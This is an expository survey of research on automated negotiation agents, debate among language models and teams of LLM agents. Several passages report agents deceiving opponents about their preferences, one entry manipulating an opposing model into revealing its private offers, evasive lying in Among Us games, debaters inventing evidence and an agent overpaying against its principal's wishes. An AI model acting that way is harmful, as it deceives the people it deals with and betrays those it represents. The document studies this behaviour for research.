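Here "start" is the agent's opening offer, "limit" is the worst deal it would accept, T is the number of rounds and β sets the shape of the curve. The table shows the prices a seller would ask with an opening offer of €100, a limit of €60 and ten rounds.

| Round | β = 0.25 | β = 1 | β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | €100 | €100 | €100 |
| 2 | €100 | €92 | €73 |
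| 5 | €98 | €80 | €66 |
| 8 | €84 | €68 | €62 |
| 10 | €60 | €60 | €60 |

Researchers call an agent with β below 1 *Boulware*, after a General Electric executive known for making unions one firm offer. An agent with β above 1 is a *conceder*. If the buyer starts at €50 and adds €4 a round, the two sides meet at about €83 with the Boulware seller, €75 with the steady one and €67 with the conceder. The seller therefore gets a higher price from this buyer by conceding late. If the buyer also concedes late, most concessions come in the last few rounds, and a small delay can end the talks without a deal.

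Faratin and his colleagues also described tactics that respond to a shrinking resource, such as the number of other sellers still available, and tactics that imitate the opponent's concessions. An agent can combine several tactics by giving each a weight.

The opponent model matters most when the agents have several issues to settle. Designers often use a shortcut and assume that the opponent cares most about the issues on which it rarely moves. If B keeps asking for delivery at 8 a.m. but is flexible about the price, A can offer the early delivery and ask for a higher price. A common acceptance rule is to take any offer at least as good as the one the agent is about to make.

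### Fifteen years of competition

The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) started in 2010 with seven entrants. It had drawn more than 850 participants by the end of the 2025 edition, according to Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues (2026), in *[COMP25] The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results*. *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (2025) describes the standard format, in which each agent has private preferences over several issues and negotiates with every other agent under a fixed protocol and deadline.

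The toughest bargainers don't necessarily win. Agent K won in 2010, but *Intra-Team Strategies for Teams Negotiating Against Competitor, Matchers, and Conceders* (2016) reports that researchers later classed another entry, IAMcrazyHaggler, as the most competitive. Winners have more often shared fairly simple methods. *A Contextual Combinatorial Bandit Approach to Negotiation* (2024) notes that most entries, including the winners, follow hand-written rules.

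In the main league in 2025, one agent negotiated with several others in turn, and the value of each deal depended on the other deals. For example, a buyer might want exactly ten units in total from its sellers. Two entries tied for first place. One searched a tree of possible later deals to a limited depth. The other negotiated each deal as if no others would follow. It used a time-dependent concession tactic like the ones from 1998, but set the rate of concession by reinforcement learning.

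A second league simulates factories that buy materials and sell products. In 2025, for the second year running, its winners relied on rules suited to the game rather than on elaborate models of their opponents. One refused any price that wouldn't cover the expected costs of manufacturing and storage. From 2020 onwards, the finalists had always beaten the previous year's winner, but in 2025 the 2024 winner of one track again had the highest score, and the 2024 winner of the other came second. Entrants may have found most of the possible improvements in this game.

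Some of the older test problems were also too easy to reward sophisticated strategies. Dave de Jonge's MiCRO strategy ranks all possible deals from best to worst for itself and proposes the best one first. It moves down the list only when the opponent makes a new offer, and otherwise repeats an earlier proposal. MiCRO has no opponent model and doesn't learn, yet it outperformed the strongest entries from four editions. De Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues (2026) explain in *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* that MiCRO exploits regularities in the classic problems. Success on those problems is therefore weak evidence that an opponent model works well.

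The main league's 2026 rules, set out in ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League (ANL) 2026* (2026), rewarded agents for deceiving each other about their preferences. An agent scored for what it gained over having no deal, and the two agents divided an extra point according to how well each had worked out the other's preferences. If A put 80 per cent of pairs of outcomes in the order B preferred, and B managed only 40 per cent for A, A got two-thirds of the point.

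An agent can also get a better deal by deceiving its opponent. In the organisers' example, Anna likes cherries best and bananas least, while Bart likes bananas best. If Anna has convinced Bart that she loves bananas too, he will think she is making a sacrifice when she offers him all the bananas in return for the apples and cherries.

### Winning alone and gaining together

A tournament can rank agents by their own average utility or by *social welfare*, the sum of both agents' utilities. ANAC used both measures in 2022, as *ChargingBoul* (2025) describes. The sum depends on how the organisers scale the utilities, but it can show that an agent's gains come at its opponents' expense. *Automated Configuration of Negotiation Strategies* (2020) gives both measures for an ANAC-style tournament whose agents included a hardliner, which always holds out for its best outcome, and a conceder. The last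 row of the table assumes that both agents get zero utility if talks fail.

| | Hardliner | Conceder |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiations that end in a deal | 50% | 96% |
| Average utility for itself | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Average utility for its opponents | 0.24 | 0.85 |
| Sum | 0.74 | 1.43 |
| Sum per completed deal | 1.48 | 1.48 |

The hardliner's deals were worth as much in total as the conceder's. It reduced joint gains only because half of its negotiations failed.

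Here the conceder also did better for itself, but with other opponents it might not have. In a hypothetical game, two hardliners never agree and get 0 each, two conceders get 6 each, and when a hardliner meets a conceder, the hardliner gets 9 and the conceder gets 2. If every opponent is a conceder, a hardliner averages 9 and a conceder 6. If four out of five opponents are hardliners, a hardliner averages 1.8 and a conceder 2.8.

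ANAC's 2026 results show how much an agent's ranking can change between tournaments. In a trial run in May with five agents, a Boulware agent came first with an average score of 5,075, and the organisers' default agent came second with 4,862. ANAC's *Tournament 18922 Results* (2026) shows that the Boulware agent scored 0 in at least a quarter of its negotiations and the maximum of 10,000 in at least another quarter. The default agent's scores varied much less. On the season's closing leaderboard, in ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League* (2026), ChangAgent led with 5,154 and the default agent was last with 1,245. The organisers had changed both the test problems and the opponents, so the stronger field explains only part of the default agent's fall.

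Scarcity can have a similar effect. De Avila-Armenta and colleagues simulated a freight market in which nine programs represented carriers and nine represented shippers. Each carrier could negotiate with every shipper at once, and a matching procedure then decided which of the agreed deals went ahead. The table shows how often three of the carriers' programs got a job and their average margin over the usual price for the route.

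| Carrier's program | Balanced market | Few carriers | Few shippers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from isolated negotiations | 62%, $90 | 84%, $142 | 16%, $41 |
| Calculates expected utility | 79%, $80 | 87%, $79 | 76%, $75 |
| Concedes by a fixed rule | 93%, −$46 | 93%, −$19 | 94%, −$62 |

The first program had learned in a setting where an agreed deal always went ahead, so it had never lost a customer to a cheaper rival. It did very well when carriers were scarce and badly when they had to compete. A one-on-one test would not have revealed this weakness. The third program makes each concession half the size of the previous one, so it concedes most of the total early. It won plenty of work this way, but at poor prices.

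De Avila-Armenta and colleagues also tried nine language models in a smaller version of this market. The models lost 32 of 36 comparisons with the two strongest programs and won none. They were open models with at most 72 billion parameters, such as Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, running on a single workstation. One got a job or a carrier only 2.5 per cent of the time because it kept exceeding a 90-second limit. The results are therefore weak evidence of how the leading models of 2026 would perform.

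### A tournament of instructions

People can enter a tournament for language models by writing instructions instead of a program, as 278 people from more than 40 countries did in a negotiation competition at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025), later published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, analyses 180,098 negotiations between 451 agents. In the final round, agents bargained over the price of a chair, a rental contract and a job contract. The contracts covered several issues, so both sides could gain by trading concessions.

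Many entrants had assumed that a ruthless agent would do best, according to MIT Sloan's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*. To test this, Vaccaro and colleagues had a language model rate each set of instructions for warmth (such as friendliness and interest in the other side's needs) and dominance (such as firmness about one's own). The same instructions could rate high on both.

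Agents with warmer instructions reached deals more often and earned more points overall, though they earned fewer points per deal. Dominant agents got better terms but failed to reach a deal more often. For example, an agent that makes a deal nine times in ten and gains 5 points each time averages 4.5, while one that gains 6 but makes a deal only seven times in ten averages 4.2.

Warm agents asked more questions and expressed more thanks, and both were associated with more deals. Dominant agents had longer conversations, which were more likely to fail. These are correlations, because the entrants chose how warm to make their agents, and those who wrote warm instructions may also have written better ones in other respects. A stricter test would vary only the tone of otherwise identical instructions.

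Some entries used methods that wouldn't work on people. One manipulated the opposing model into revealing the offers it was prepared to make, and was among the best at getting value for itself. But the competition also scored agents on how satisfied their opponents were, and on that measure this agent ranked at about the 12th percentile. Bargaining theory usually assumes that an agent can decide how much of its private information to reveal, which is false if an opponent can extract the information by attacking the model.

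The entry that earned the most points in the contract negotiations was instructed to work out both sides' priorities and its own limits before it started, and to keep this analysis hidden. It was in the 99th percentile for joint gains, and its opponents' satisfaction ratings were the second highest in the competition. The opponents were language models, but Vaccaro and colleagues found a correlation of 0.58 between language models' satisfaction ratings and people's.

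### Which model wins?

A company that wants an agent to negotiate for it may care more about which model the agent uses than about the instructions it is given. On 5 December 2026 Yale University publicised an analysis of 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading models. Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) reports that the announcement named neither the models nor the winner. *PieArena* (2026), an earlier benchmark by researchers mainly at Yale, has models negotiate business-school cases against each other and reports performance at the level of MBA students.

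A model's ranking also depends on whom it faces. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), 18 models bargained with simulated suppliers. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest with 0.81 and Kimi K2.6 lowest with 0.60, while accepting the first quote would have scored 0.50. The choice of model affected the score more than the supplier's behaviour did, but a model could still move up to 13 places in the ranking against a different kind of supplier. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), GPT-5.4 never went over its budget, but it reached a deal with a stubborn seller only 6.6 per cent of the time.

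### Fixed rules and the even split

Tournaments show which agents beat others, but not how close any of them comes to the best possible result. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) therefore uses problems with known solutions. In one, two agents divide 100 units each of goods X and Y. The first agent values X at 2 a unit and Y at 1, and the second values X at 1 and Y at 2. If each takes all of the good it values more, each gets 200, which is also the Nash bargaining solution. An even split of both goods looks fair but gives each agent 150, only 75 per cent of the possible total.

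Albayaydh and Zhao tested two fairly small models under three sets of rules, with 30 trials for each set. The agents talked freely, used a fixed message format with turns, or used that format with a program that checked each message before it went out.

| Model | Measure | Free talk | Fixed format | Format and checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Trials with a deal | 90% | 100% | 100% |
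| | Share of possible total, when they agreed | 75% | 76% | 78% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Trials with a deal | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| | Share of possible total, when they agreed | 76% | 84% | 83% |

The fixed format raised the agreement rate less than these figures suggest. Albayaydh and Zhao read the smaller model's three failed conversations and found that two had ended in deals the scoring program had missed, so the true agreement rate was about 97 per cent. In free talk, both models got roughly the value of an even split, and only the larger model did much better with a fixed format. The checker helped mainly by making results more consistent, especially for the smaller model.

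The second problem was an auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. These rules are incentive-compatible, like the depot's rule for awarding an errand. The item was worth 90 to one agent, and 65 and 40 to the other two. Llama 4 Scout's winning bid was exactly 90 in all 30 auctions. Llama 3.1's winning bid was 90 in only one of 30, although the agent that valued the item most won every time.

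This difference was less serious than it sounds. Llama 3.1's winning bids ranged from 75 to 100. If the other bidders bid their true values, any bid above 65 wins the item for 65, so the inaccurate bids cost nothing. With a closer rival, they would have mattered. A bid of 75 would lose to a rival that values the item at 80, and a bid of 100 could win it for 95, which is more than it is worth. Incentive-compatible rules make honest bidding the best choice, but they don't ensure that an agent will bid honestly.

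In the third problem, three agents had to divide five tasks and all accept exactly the same division within six rounds. They succeeded in one of 24 trials. Albayaydh and Zhao report this as a failed experiment. By mistake, all three versions gave the agents the same strict message rules, and the researchers ran out of computing quota after testing only one version. They also kept no transcripts, so they could only guess whether the models or the set-up caused the failures.

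### How much to tell the other side

*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents find better deals when they know each other's preferences. It used ten models, usually having a model negotiate with copies of itself. In one set of trials the agents knew only the order of the others' preferences or costs, and in another the exact numbers. The table shows the percentage of the maximum total gain they achieved.

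| Test and model | Order only | Exact numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Auction, Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6 | 64.1 |
| Auction, Grok 4.7 | 97.4 | 62.1 |
| Auction, Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6 | 92.0 |
| Trade in two goods, GPT-6 Sol | 97.7 | 90.8 |
| Trade in two goods, GPT-6 Luna | 68.9 | 79.0 |
| Trade in two goods, Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1 | 85.6 |

In each auction, three buyers and three sellers named their prices at the same time and couldn't revise them. The auction paired the highest bid with the lowest asking price, and so on, and a pair traded only if the bid was at least as high as the asking price. With exact numbers, the models still matched almost all the right pairs, but both sides tried to take too much of the gain. If a seller with costs of €50 knows that a buyer would pay €90, it may ask for €85. If the buyer knows the seller's costs, it may offer €55. They then don't trade and lose a gain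 of €40, which they would have secured by both naming the same price anywhere between €50 and €90.

Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that secret values can make full efficiency impossible, and these results show that revealing the values doesn't guarantee it either. When both values are known, it is a Nash equilibrium for both agents to name the same price, for any price between the values. The theory doesn't predict which price they will choose, and the agents had no chance to talk.

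In the trading test, two agents exchanged goods through conversation. With two goods, knowing the order of preferences was usually enough to find a good exchange, but an agent with exact numbers could also judge how far to push the other. In markets that gave the second agent more room to push, exact numbers raised the share of GPT-6 Sol's second agent by 11 percentage points of the maximum total and cut the first agent's by 22.5. A company that owned the second agent would call this a success, although the pair lost value overall. With ten goods, good exchanges were harder to find, and exact numbers improved the results of nine of the ten models.

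Erdogan and colleagues also had pairs of agents bargain over a single price, which allows a direct comparison with theory. With two messages, one agent makes an offer and the other accepts or rejects it. In a subgame perfect equilibrium, the agent that makes the offer gets almost all of the gain. GPT-5.1 behaved nearly that way when it knew the exact numbers. Sellers got 97.3 per cent of the gain when they made the offer and 0.4 per cent when they received it.

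The prediction is the same for six messages, because the agent that starts also makes the last offer and delay doesn't reduce the gain. But GPT-5.1's sellers now got 74.5 per cent of the gain when they started and 32.6 per cent when they didn't. Claude Opus 5.5 divided it almost equally, while a seller using Grok 4.7 still took 98.7 per cent if it started. So most of these models moved from the predicted split towards equal shares when they had longer to talk. They may have learned norms of fairness from human text, or they may not have reasoned backwards from the last message. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

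A designer could also give the exact numbers to a mediator instead of to the opposing agent. Erdogan and colleagues tested a mediator that proposed exchanges to maximise the total gain, subject to both agents' consent. With full information, the results were nearly the best possible. But the researchers gave the mediator the true values. Agents that had to report their own values might lie, as A did about its parcels.

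### Deals without a tomorrow

These tests give every agent exact preferences, carry out each deal automatically and usually give an agent no reason to care what its opponent will do next time. In ANAC's 2026 league, agents met the same opponents several times, but the rules forbade them to store anything between negotiations, so a deceptive agent couldn't get a bad reputation. The MIT competition consisted of single encounters, so its satisfaction score was only a proxy for an opponent's willingness to deal again.

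A real agent may also misunderstand or ignore what its principal wants. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a simulated sale in which a buyer hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone, but the buyer's agent agreed to pay $900. Even when given exact preferences, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept an offer worse than no deal in 8.9 per cent of the single-price negotiations in which it knew nothing about its opponent's value or costs. Tournament scores averaged over many negotiations can hide how much a single bad deal costs the buyer.

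## Experiments on debate between language models

The agents in the negotiation tests mostly exchanged offers. Researchers have also had language models exchange reasons, usually about questions in which none of the models has a stake. In the standard method, *multi-agent debate*:

1. Several agents answer the same question independently and explain their reasoning.
2. Each agent reads the others' answers and reasons, then keeps or changes its own answer.
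3. The agents repeat step 2 for a fixed number of rounds, often two or three.
4. The most common final answer becomes the group's answer.

Yilun Du and four colleagues introduced this debate method in 2023. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) reports that it brought significant gains over a single agent for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on arithmetic, factual questions and biographies. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) reuses Du's prompt, which presents the other agents' solutions as "additional advice" and tells the agent to examine all the solutions and update its answer. The prompt does not ask the agent to refute or defend any of them.

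### Debate against a simple vote

Three agents that debate for three rounds write nine answers, so it is unfair to compare them with a single agent that writes one answer. Suppose a question has two possible answers and a model picks the right one 60 per cent of the time. The majority of nine independent answers will then be right about 73 per cent of the time, even though no agent has read another's answer.

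Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, therefore compared debates among five agents with a vote on five independent answers. They used two small models and seven tests ranging from arithmetic to medicine. The table shows average accuracy.

| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Debate, two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
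| Debate, five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |

The vote did better with less computation, though debate did better on some tests. On common-sense questions, for example, Qwen scored 85.7 per cent after two rounds of debate and 83.0 per cent with the vote. On arithmetic, debate scored 76 per cent and the vote scored 99 per cent.

Ferreira and colleagues gave both methods nine answers per question. They averaged the results of 23 open models.

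| Task | One agent | Debate | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| School maths problems | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| Academic questions | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| Common-sense questions | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |
| Biographies (correct share of checkable claims) | 54.6% | 55.6% | 64.6% |

Debate roughly matched the vote on the first three tasks and did worse on the other two. It also used 3.4 times as many tokens (the pieces of text a model processes), because the agents read each other's reasoning in every round. Nearly all its benefit came from the first exchange.

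Ferreira and colleagues also found a fault that can make debate look worse than it is. Some debates grew too long for the models' settings, so the agents returned empty answers, which counted as wrong. In one comparison, correcting this cut debate's average disadvantage from 1.8 points to 0.1. The researchers chose small models because the strongest ones already answer most of these questions correctly, leaving debate little to improve. The results therefore provide little evidence of how the leading models would do on problems they find hard.

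Choi and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for debate's weak results. In their model, an agent has points for each possible answer and chooses an answer with a probability proportional to that answer's points. Each time it reads an answer, it adds a point to that answer. If all five agents start with six points for the right answer and four for the wrong one, each has a 60 per cent chance of choosing the right answer. Of the five answers an agent reads, including its own, three are right on average. It then has an average of nine points out of 15 for the right answer, which is still 60 per cent. A process like this, whose expected next value always equals its current value, is a *martingale*. Individual agents may become more or less accurate, but debate doesn't improve their accuracy on average.

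However, the agents in this proof only count answers. If they could recognise a better argument, their answers would shift towards the truth. The proof therefore describes debates in which the quality of an argument has no effect. It had some effect in Ferreira and colleagues' debates, where agents corrected wrong answers about twice as often as they abandoned right ones, but voting on independent answers worked equally well for the same amount of computation.

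### Giving up a correct answer

In other experiments, reading each other's reasons lowered teams' accuracy more often than it raised it. Wynn and colleagues formed ten teams of three from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Compared with a vote on the agents' first answers, debate lowered the accuracy of all ten teams on common-sense questions, seven on academic questions and four on school maths. The largest fall was from 40 to 28 per cent, on academic questions, in a team of one Llama agent and two weaker Mistral agents.

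Agents were most likely to abandon a correct answer when no other agent agreed with them. Wynn and colleagues told agents that they would receive a payoff for each correct answer, but this didn't significantly reduce the problem. The payoff existed only in the prompt, so the test doesn't show what would happen if developers trained models with a real reward for keeping a correct answer when others disagree.

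An agent may also change its answer just because someone asks it to think again. To separate the two effects, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, had ten copies of a model revise their answers after reading each other's reasoning, after reading reasoning about unrelated problems, or after reconsidering their own answers alone. The table shows accuracy on hard maths problems, after a final vote in every column except the first.

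| Model | One attempt | Each other's reasoning | Unrelated reasoning | Alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25.6% | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.7% | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 24.7% | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |

Qwen's accuracy was more than twice as high with debate as without it (first two columns), but the agents did at least as well when they had nothing relevant to read, so the gain is not evidence that debate helped. Ministral agents with a correct answer abandoned it 70 per cent of the time after reading the others' reasoning. At least one of the ten agents had the correct answer to 53 per cent of the problems, but the group chose it for only 20.7 per cent.

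On hard academic questions, Qwen agents gave the previous round's most popular answer 85.5 per cent of the time. Agents may agree because an answer is right, so the comparison with agents working alone is better evidence of conformity. Debate raised agreement from 81.7 to 90.1 per cent and lowered accuracy from 66.7 to 60.7 per cent. The agents tended to follow the majority and the peer that claimed the most confidence, but Bertalanič and Fortuna found that all the models were extremely overconfident. Some designers filter out answers with low stated confidence, but *Group Perspective Matters* (2026) warns that this may make conformity worse.

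Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, which neither a debate nor a vote can correct. Different models share fewer mistakes. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, had pairs of models look for mistakes in GPT-4's replies. Always choosing the right answer when either model had it would leave 18 to 77 per cent fewer errors than the better model made alone, depending on the pair and the task.

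### When another agent's reasons help

Chen and colleagues varied the agents' goals. In competitive debates, each agent tried to convince a judge of the answer assigned to it. In consensus debates, the agents tried to agree. In collaborative debates, they tried to give the judge whatever evidence was missing. Collaborating agents had to support their claims with quotations, which a program checked, and point out weaknesses in their own arguments.

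The table shows results for GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B, averaged over ten runs. Scores are out of 100 and give more weight to finding real mistakes than to avoiding false alarms.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 81.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B alone | 77.3 |
| Competitive debate | 62.1 |
| Consensus debate | 82.1 |
| Collaborative debate | 83.5 |

Competing agents invented evidence and made overconfident claims, while agents seeking consensus often repeated each other. Collaborative debate beat voting when both used the same amount of computation. But when GPT-4o-mini collaborated with the weaker Mistral Small, the pair scored 79.4, lower than GPT-4o-mini's score alone. Exchanging reasons therefore helped most when the models were different but about equally capable.

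Using different models doesn't by itself make debate better than voting. Ferreira and colleagues' three-model teams scored about one point lower in debate than in a vote among the same models. The checked quotations may explain Chen and colleagues' better result, although the two experiments also used different tasks.

Debate can be more accurate than a vote even when all the agents use the same model. In *MADIAVE* (2025), two GPT-4o agents inferred product attributes that weren't stated directly. With ten model calls for each method, debate was right 87.9 per cent of the time and a vote 86.7 per cent. Debate calls have longer inputs, so an equal number of calls doesn't mean equal computation.

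*Think More or Read More?* (2026) analyses this trade-off mathematically. Tokens that an agent spends on reading are no longer available for thinking, so debate can beat thinking alone only if reading raises the best accuracy the agent could reach. Reading can do this when another agent has private information, since B cannot learn what is in A's report by thinking longer about the western road.

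### Computing a verdict from the arguments

Dung's definitions determine which arguments succeed, but someone has to supply the arguments. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, have a language model do this. Their system, ArgLLM, decides whether a claim is true:

1. The model writes arguments for and against the claim. It can also write arguments for and against those arguments.
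2. The model gives each argument a strength between 0 and 1.
3. A fixed formula combines the strengths into a score for the claim.
4. The system calls the claim true if the score is above 0.5.

One example is the claim that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain. The model Mixtral classified this as false, whether it answered directly or reasoned step by step. As part of ArgLLM, it generated a supporting argument that Kepler's works had been controversial, with a strength of 0.85, and an attacking argument about the lack of precise historical records, with a strength of 0.70.

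The claim has a starting score v. When the support is stronger than the attack, the formula raises this to

v + (1 − v) × (support − attack).

The final score was 0.75, so ArgLLM classified the claim as true. This implies that v, the score before the model considered the arguments, was about 0.71. The arguments therefore added only about 0.04.

A user can contest the verdict by adding an argument or changing a strength. If a user objects, with a strength of 0.9, that a controversial book isn't necessarily a banned one, the supporting argument's strength falls to 0.85 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.085. The argument against the claim is now stronger by 0.615, so the claim's score falls to 0.71 × (1 − 0.615), or about 0.27, and the verdict changes to false.

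In an ordinary conversation, the user could make the same objection, but the model might ignore it. ArgLLM's formula guarantees that the objection counts toward the verdict, though a mistaken user can overturn a correct verdict in the same way. The user can also see exactly how the strengths produced the verdict, but not why the model chose those strengths.

Freedman and colleagues tested ArgLLM on claims adapted from three sets of questions, one of them medical. It was about as accurate as direct answers and step-by-step reasoning, so its main advantage is that people can inspect and contest the verdict. *MArgE* (2025) extends the method to several models and combines their arguments in one framework.

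### Debaters that want different things

Competitive debate did badly in Chen and colleagues' experiment, but it can help a human judge. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue for opposite answers to questions such as whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic flights or only supported early research. The researchers balanced the judges so that about half started with a false belief about the general topic.

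People's accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after they read a debate. When a single model argued for one answer, which might be the wrong one, accuracy didn't improve. Reading both sides therefore helped, although 57.6 per cent is not far above the 50 per cent that guessing would achieve. Among model judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from about 85 to 90 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85 to 79 per cent, a drop that could be due to chance.

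The debaters in that experiment argued for the sides they were given, but had no further goal. In the game Among Us, players talk to survive. Most are crewmates, who win by finishing their tasks or voting out all the impostors. The impostors win by killing crewmates until the two sides are equal in number. For *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran 1,100 text-based games, each with four to eight agents, all using Llama 3.2. They then had Gemini classify each statement made in meetings by type of speech act.

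By their count, 98 per cent of the statements were *directives*, such as "Let's all check Electrical next." Statements of fact made up 1.7 per cent of impostors' statements and 0.5 per cent of crewmates'. These figures are doubtful, because Gemini labelled only 40.9 per cent of the statements the same way in all three runs. If each run had labelled 98 per cent of them as directives, all three would have agreed on at least 94 per cent.

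Gemini was more consistent when it classified deception, giving 87.2 per cent of statements the same label in all three runs. Vague or evasive language made up 91.2 per cent of the deception it identified, and outright falsehoods only 2.2 per cent. In a typical evasive statement, a player said it had been near a room but hadn't really seen what happened. The categories don't allow for a player who is vague because it saw nothing, so the study may overstate how much deception there was.

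Agents were evasive more often in games where more players were voted out, but those games also had more meetings in which to talk. Milkowski and Weninger found no reliable link between any kind of deception and winning. How much the agents talked also made little difference, but crews that voted out more players won more often. Llama 3.2 is a fairly weak model by current standards, and a stronger one might lie more often or more successfully.

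### What a majority vote leaves out

Most of these experiments don't test the ideas proposed in argumentation theory. Suppose three agents repeat B's report that the western road is clear, and A points out that the report is about another road. Under Dung's definitions, A's objection defeats the report however many agents repeat it. In a standard debate, the three agents may ignore the objection and outvote A. ArgLLM is closer to the theory because attacks between arguments determine its verdict, but in its basic form a single model writes the arguments for both sides.

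The agents in most debates also have the same information and the same goal of finding the right answer. Argumentation-based negotiation is for agents that know different things and want different outcomes, and an answer key can't show whether such agents have reached a good agreement.

*What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) reports an experiment in which groups of two or three recent models, including three versions of GPT-5.6, discussed 50 political and social questions with no answer key. When told to be friendly, the models strongly agreed with each other in 71 to 96 per cent of replies, depending on the group, compared with only 10 to 19 per cent when told to be hostile. Yet in over 92 per cent of cases, a model's last answer was the same as its first.

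A model's "I agree" is therefore weak evidence that it has changed its position. If A and B used such models to divide their parcels, they would still need a protocol defining when agreement becomes a commitment. But Qian's models gained nothing by persuading each other and had no deal to make. A more direct test would give two agents different owners, private reports about the road and a set of deliveries to divide. Some pairs could exchange only offers, while others could also give reasons, and researchers could compare how many kilometres each owner saved.

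## Experiments on teams of language-model agents

Most teams of language-model agents divide a job among their members, whereas in a debate every agent answers the whole question. One company usually owns all the agents in a team, so they have a common interest. In *Rethinking Multi-agent Systems in the Era of LLMs*, Wooldridge connects these teams with the field's original aim of building teams of experts that could solve problems that no single member could solve alone.

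### Three common arrangements

Suppose a company wants a report that compares three suppliers. A team could divide the work in several ways.

| Arrangement | How the team would write the report | Classic counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator and workers | One agent gives each worker a supplier to investigate, then combines their findings | The manager and contractors of the contract net |
| Equals with a shared workspace | Each agent posts what it finds where the others can read it, and picks its next job from what is missing | The blackboard system |
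| Fixed pipeline | One agent collects the figures, the next compares them and the last writes the report | Workflow software |

Teams of language-model agents only loosely resemble the contract net. Their coordinator usually assigns jobs without collecting the bids that a contract-net manager uses to judge how suitable each contractor is. The teams are closer to the blackboard systems that speech-recognition researchers built in the 1970s, in which specialist parts of a program read and wrote partial solutions in a common store, the blackboard. Partial global planning later served a similar purpose for sensing stations that had no common store.

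*Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) describes the trade-off between the first two arrangements. When a coordinator does the planning, the team depends heavily on that agent. A team of equals avoids this, but its eventual organisation depends on a long series of local decisions.

### One agent or several?

As with debate, a fair comparison gives a single agent as much computation as the team. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) therefore tried to hold the budget constant in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They gave nine models the same prompts and tools and had them work alone or in one of four kinds of team: a coordinator with workers, a group of equals, agents that never communicated and whose answers were joined together by a program, and a hybrid with a coordinator and workers who could also talk to each other. The table shows the share of tasks completed, calculated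 from their results.

| Task | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% (coordinator) | 55% (separate agents) |
| Web research | 32% | 35% (equals) | 21% (separate agents) |
| Office tasks | 63% | 66% (equals) | 56% (separate agents) |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% (separate agents) | 28% (coordinator) |
| Fixing software | 52% | 51% (hybrid) | 44% (separate agents) |
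| Crafting in Minecraft | 57% | 35% (hybrid) | 17% (separate agents) |

On average, the teams did 0.3 per cent worse than single agents, but the results varied very widely. Financial analysis is easy to divide, because one agent can follow the regulatory news while another reads company filings and a third assesses the effect on operations. Crafting is a short series of steps, each of which depends on the last. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks into place and crafted the wall. A team had one agent look up the recipe and a second check supplies that all the agents could already see, although the third could have done the whole task alone.

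Communication between agents added many turns and tokens. A single agent took about 7 turns on average, a team with a coordinator took 28, and a hybrid team took 44. The coordinator's team had about a third as many successes per thousand tokens as the single agent, and the hybrid team had about a fifth. These figures are hard to reconcile with equal budgets, because the overall success rates were nearly the same. Perhaps messages between agents didn't count towards the budget, which would have favoured the teams.

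Kim and colleagues derive a rule of thumb that extra agents are unlikely to help when one agent already succeeds more than about 45 per cent of the time. The rule was right for 15 of the 16 combinations of model and task they checked in software repair and command-line work. Office tasks are an exception, because a team of equals did better than a single agent that already succeeded 63 per cent of the time. In the journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, they call the threshold a practical selection rule, not a universal principle. The strongest models they tested were from the generation of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer models will pass 45 per cent on more of these tasks, but people will also give them harder ones.

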